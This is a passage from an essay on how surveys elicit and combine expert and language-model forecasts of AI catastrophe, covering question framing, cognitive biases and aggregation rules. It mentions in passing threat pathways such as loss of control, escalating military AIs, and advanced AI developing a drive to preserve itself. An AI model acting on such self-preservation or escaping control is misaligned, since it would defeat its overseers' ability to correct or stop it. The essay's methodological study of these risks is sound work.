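Saeri and colleagues warn against this, because they did not ask about combinations and expect the outcomes to be correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs in both of the first two rows, and competition between developers is more a shared cause of the other dangers than a separate danger.

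The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same group repeatedly, uses a much stricter definition of catastrophe, the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from May and June 2026. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08, 1 and 2 percent. With rapid progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100 is 15 percent.

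The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gives this a 62 percent chance by 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, give it 70 percent, and the public gives it 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, and less often from transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon. These forecasts give some support for taking AI failures seriously as a pathway to catastrophe, but they are little evidence about what could end a civilization, because the event they describe is so much smaller.

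The LEAP question closest to concentrated power is about democracy. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Authoritarian governments can fall, so this outcome too is well short of lock-in.

The closest thing to a repeat of the 2020 question was a survey of language models, not people. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models one of the 2023 questions and had each choose the most likely cause from a list of four. Loss of control over AI received 88 percent of the answers, competitive pressure 10 percent, accidents within organizations 1 percent, and malicious use almost none.

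An 88 percent share of the answers does not mean an 88 percent probability. If every model assigned 40 percent to loss of control and 35 percent to competition, every model would choose loss of control. The list also put humanity's gradual displacement by automated companies under competition, so models could not choose it as a separate answer.

The models' median estimate of the total risk was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their estimates ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the median was 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk doubts that the models' estimates are independent, because the models probably learned from published surveys and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys or experts.

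### Who answers, and which question they answer

An audience at Harvard answered almost the same question as the 2023 researchers, and the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers several reasons why this was higher than the researchers' median. People who go to an event about existential risk are probably already worried about it. The organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have made people imagine AI development without restraint. The audience also chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

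Respondents' answers may also depend on who is asking. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports an online survey whose estimates ran higher than others from similar groups. Commenters suggested two explanations, neither of which was tested: respondents had read the forum's debate first, or they knew that the person running the survey thought the risk was high and leaned toward that view themselves.

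Even careful organizations can misreport what a forecast measures. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a result about AI progress in *Introducing LEAP*. The report had presented panellists' predictions of how their fellow panellists would answer as the panellists' own probabilities. A panellist who thinks something has a 5 percent chance, but expects colleagues to say 30, should write 30 when asked to predict their answers and 5 when asked for their own probability.

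Results also differ when the question is open-ended. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post about findings that Nature had covered, reports that 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk when asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent. The title overstates the finding, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, find that alarming, and still name something that is hurting people now. The idea that only 3 percent are worried also doesn't fit a survey reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI.

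### What people forget when it isn't on the list

The "other" category got the largest share in the 2020 survey, and there is reason to think it was still too small. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. One group saw six causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism) plus "all other problems", and estimated how many of every hundred failures came from each. On average, they attributed 7.8 of every hundred to "all other problems".

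A second group saw a list without the starting system, the ignition or vandalism, which the first group had blamed for 39 failures in a hundred. Everything missing from the list belonged under "all other problems", so the second group should have given that category about 46.8. They gave it 14. A third group's list left out the battery, the fuel system and the engine instead, and they gave the same category 22.7 when it should have been 61.1. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

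The 2020 respondents were also given a short list, which left out several of the best-described pathways. As experts with strong views about AI, they may have done better than the mechanics. But if Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had listed AI war, permanent rule and failing infrastructure separately, those three together might well have received more than the 20 percent that respondents gave to the whole "other" category.

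Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this kind of result in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge a description of an event, and they judge it by how much support for it comes to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Splitting an event into parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, so the parts together get at least as much support as the whole. For example, if "AI war" has a support of 1 and "no AI war" has 9, the probability of an AI war is 10 percent. If a survey instead asks separately about a war that starts by accident and one that starts on purpose, each might have a support of 0.8 while the alternative stays at 9. Each then gets a probability of 8.2 percent, and the total is over 16 percent.

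In one experiment, Stanford students estimated how Americans die. One group attributed 58 percent of deaths to natural causes. Another group, asked about natural causes separately, attributed 22 percent to heart disease, 18 percent to cancer and 33 percent to other natural causes, for a total of 73 percent. More than 90 percent of deaths are natural, so the more detailed question produced the better answer. But splitting up unnatural deaths raised their total from 32 to 53 percent, much further from the truth. A longer list raises the total even when the total was already too high.

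This effect can make estimates of AI catastrophe too high when someone lists six pathways to catastrophe but leaves "no catastrophe" as a single item, and too low when someone lists many ways to survive but only one way to fail.

The number of boxes on a form can matter as well. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people start near an equal split between the options in front of them and don't move far enough away from it. Saeri and colleagues had experts divide 100 points among five levels of harm, of which "catastrophic" was one, so an equal split would give it 20 percent. An expert who really believed in a 1 percent chance, but stayed a fifth of the way towards an equal split, would write

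0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 percent.

In the study, experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe, even with safeguards. The format of the questions may be part of the reason.

The 2020 survey shows a similar pattern. An equal split between six options gives each 16.7 percent, and the mean answers for the five scenarios were between 15 and 18 percent. Respondents may have been unsure and spread their answers evenly, or they may have held strong opinions that cancelled out, as in the invented table of three people, where every mean is 33.3 but nobody gave an answer near that. The wide spread of individual answers favours the second explanation, though both probably contributed.

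### Stories that seem too likely, chains that seem too unlikely

A detailed story can seem more probable than a general one that includes it, an error Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. One experiment in their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* involved 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year, and on average gave it 0.14 percent. Others estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations that year, and gave it 0.47 percent. The invasion gave people a reason to expect a break, but the second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because a break after an invasion is only one of the ways a break could happen.

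Scenarios about AI have a lot of this kind of detail. Reading how a false alarm leads two military AIs to escalate within minutes can raise a person's estimate of the probability of AI war, even though each added detail makes that exact story less likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy works in the opposite direction. A person lists many steps that an outcome supposedly needs, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a very small number. Yudkowsky blames the same two mistakes that Soares saw in Carlsmith's chain: leaving out other routes to the outcome and setting the probabilities of later steps too low. He adds that people don't like to write 95 or 99 percent even where it is warranted.

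His best-known example is Nate Silver's August 2015 article on Donald Trump's chances of becoming the Republican presidential candidate. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive. If the chance of surviving each is 50 percent, the chance of surviving all six is 0.5⁶, or about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. One outcome can't prove a 2 percent forecast wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages has better than a 50 percent chance of surviving the fifth. Silver later criticized his own reasoning.

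Reluctance to write extreme numbers can by itself push a total estimate up or down, depending on how the model combines the probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a true probability of 95 percent, and a cautious expert writes 80 percent for each. The estimated probability of catastrophe falls from 74 to 26 percent. Now suppose any one of ten independent pathways is enough to cause a catastrophe, each with a true probability of 0.5 percent, and the same expert writes 5 percent for each. The estimate rises from about 5 to 40 percent. The same caution would make the expert look like an optimist in the first study and a pessimist in the second.

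### Averaging people who disagree

The ordinary average of estimates of 1 and 50 percent is 25.5 percent, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 9 percent. With real experts the gap can be proportionally larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. If these are treated as two forecasts, their ordinary average is about 10 percent, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7 percent.

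The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gives an example from another field. Three forecasters put the chance of an accidental biological or chemical catastrophe at 10, 2 and 0.8 percent. Samotsvety combined these into 2.6 percent using a geometric mean, whereas an ordinary average would give 4.3 percent.

In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues found that a version of the geometric rule that also moved the result further from 50 percent was more accurate than the ordinary average on questions about world politics. The researchers could check this because the answers were known within months, but nobody can check which rule works best for extinction.

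The geometric rule also gives a result of zero if anyone answers exactly zero, whatever everyone else answers. Some of the researchers surveyed in 2023 answered 0 percent, so the rule is useless for that survey unless somebody first removes or changes their answers.

The other problem arises when pathways are combined. Suppose AI war and permanent rule exclude each other. One expert gives them 10 and 1 percent, and a second gives them 1 and 10, so both put the total at 11 percent. The ordinary average is 5.5 percent for each pathway, which preserves that total. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2 percent for each, or 6.5 percent in total, which neither expert believes. When adding up exclusive pathways, it is therefore safer to use the ordinary average or to pool the experts' totals directly.

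No rule can make up for experts who all rely on the same evidence. If the errors of n people have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, Kauk's 241 language models are worth about two.

Human experts' estimates may not be very independent either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Experts in one tend to see AI as a tool that its users can always switch off, while those in the other expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. An expert's cluster probably affects their estimate for every pathway that involves a takeover, and averaging across both clusters can produce an estimate that hardly any expert would give. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so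 the relative size of the clusters is uncertain.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A correct calculation can still mislead if its assumptions are false. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dealt with this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper prompted by fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

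P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

When an argument produces a tiny probability of disaster, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Suppose physicists argue that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the physicists' estimate.

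For AI, the formula matters much more to sceptics than to pessimists. Take the two groups from the adversarial collaboration, and suppose each has a 10 percent chance of reasoning from a flawed model. If the risk in that case is 5 percent, the sceptics' figure becomes

0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 5 ≈ 0.6 percent,

which is five times higher. The concerned group's figure falls from 20 to 18.5 percent.

A sceptic has two good replies. First, 0.12 percent may already be an overall judgement that allows for being wrong, in which case applying the formula counts the same doubt twice. The formula suits the output of an explicit model, such as a chain or a fault tree. Second, the 5 percent is arbitrary. By definition it applies when the best available argument has failed, so there is little to base it on, yet the answer is nearly proportional to it.

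### Checks that would expose these errors

The easiest precaution is to define the outcome, the period and the assumptions before anyone gives a number, and to say where overlapping cases belong. A comment in Samotsvety's forecasts notes that one category overlaps with AI and that it isn't clear whether wars caused by AI count there, an ambiguity that a sentence in the instructions would have resolved.

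Researchers can measure how listing pathways changes experts' estimates by dividing a panel at random. One half estimates the total risk, and the other half estimates the pathways and their overlaps. If the first half's estimate is 5 percent and the second half's answers combine to 15 percent, the difference comes mostly from the way of asking, provided the groups are large enough to rule out chance. A third group could get a shorter list. If its estimate for "other" isn't higher by about the probability the second group gave the missing pathways, it is underestimating what the list leaves out, as people did in the car example.

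It also helps to ask about survival in as much detail as catastrophe. People who have estimated the probability of each step towards disaster could do the same for each way of avoiding it, without seeing their earlier answers. If the resulting probabilities of catastrophe and survival add up to 130 percent, at least one set of estimates needs revising. When the steps form a chain, people should also estimate the final outcome directly and explain any large gap between that estimate and the product of the steps' probabilities.

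To combine pathways, a survey needs questions that Saeri and colleagues left out, such as how likely permanent rule would be if an AI war had happened. Even rough answers would narrow the range of possible totals. Publishing each person's anonymized answers would let readers see how much the conclusion depends on whether they use the mean, the median or the geometric rule. Saeri and colleagues have released their data, as has Kauk.

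Finally, forecasters can make predictions that can be checked soon. The median expert on the LEAP panel expects Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. An accurate forecast of cybercrime losses would be weak evidence that a forecaster is right about extinction, because a person can be good at extending a trend and poor at judging something that has never happened. But being badly wrong about cybercrime several years in a row would be a reason to trust a forecaster's longer-range estimates less.
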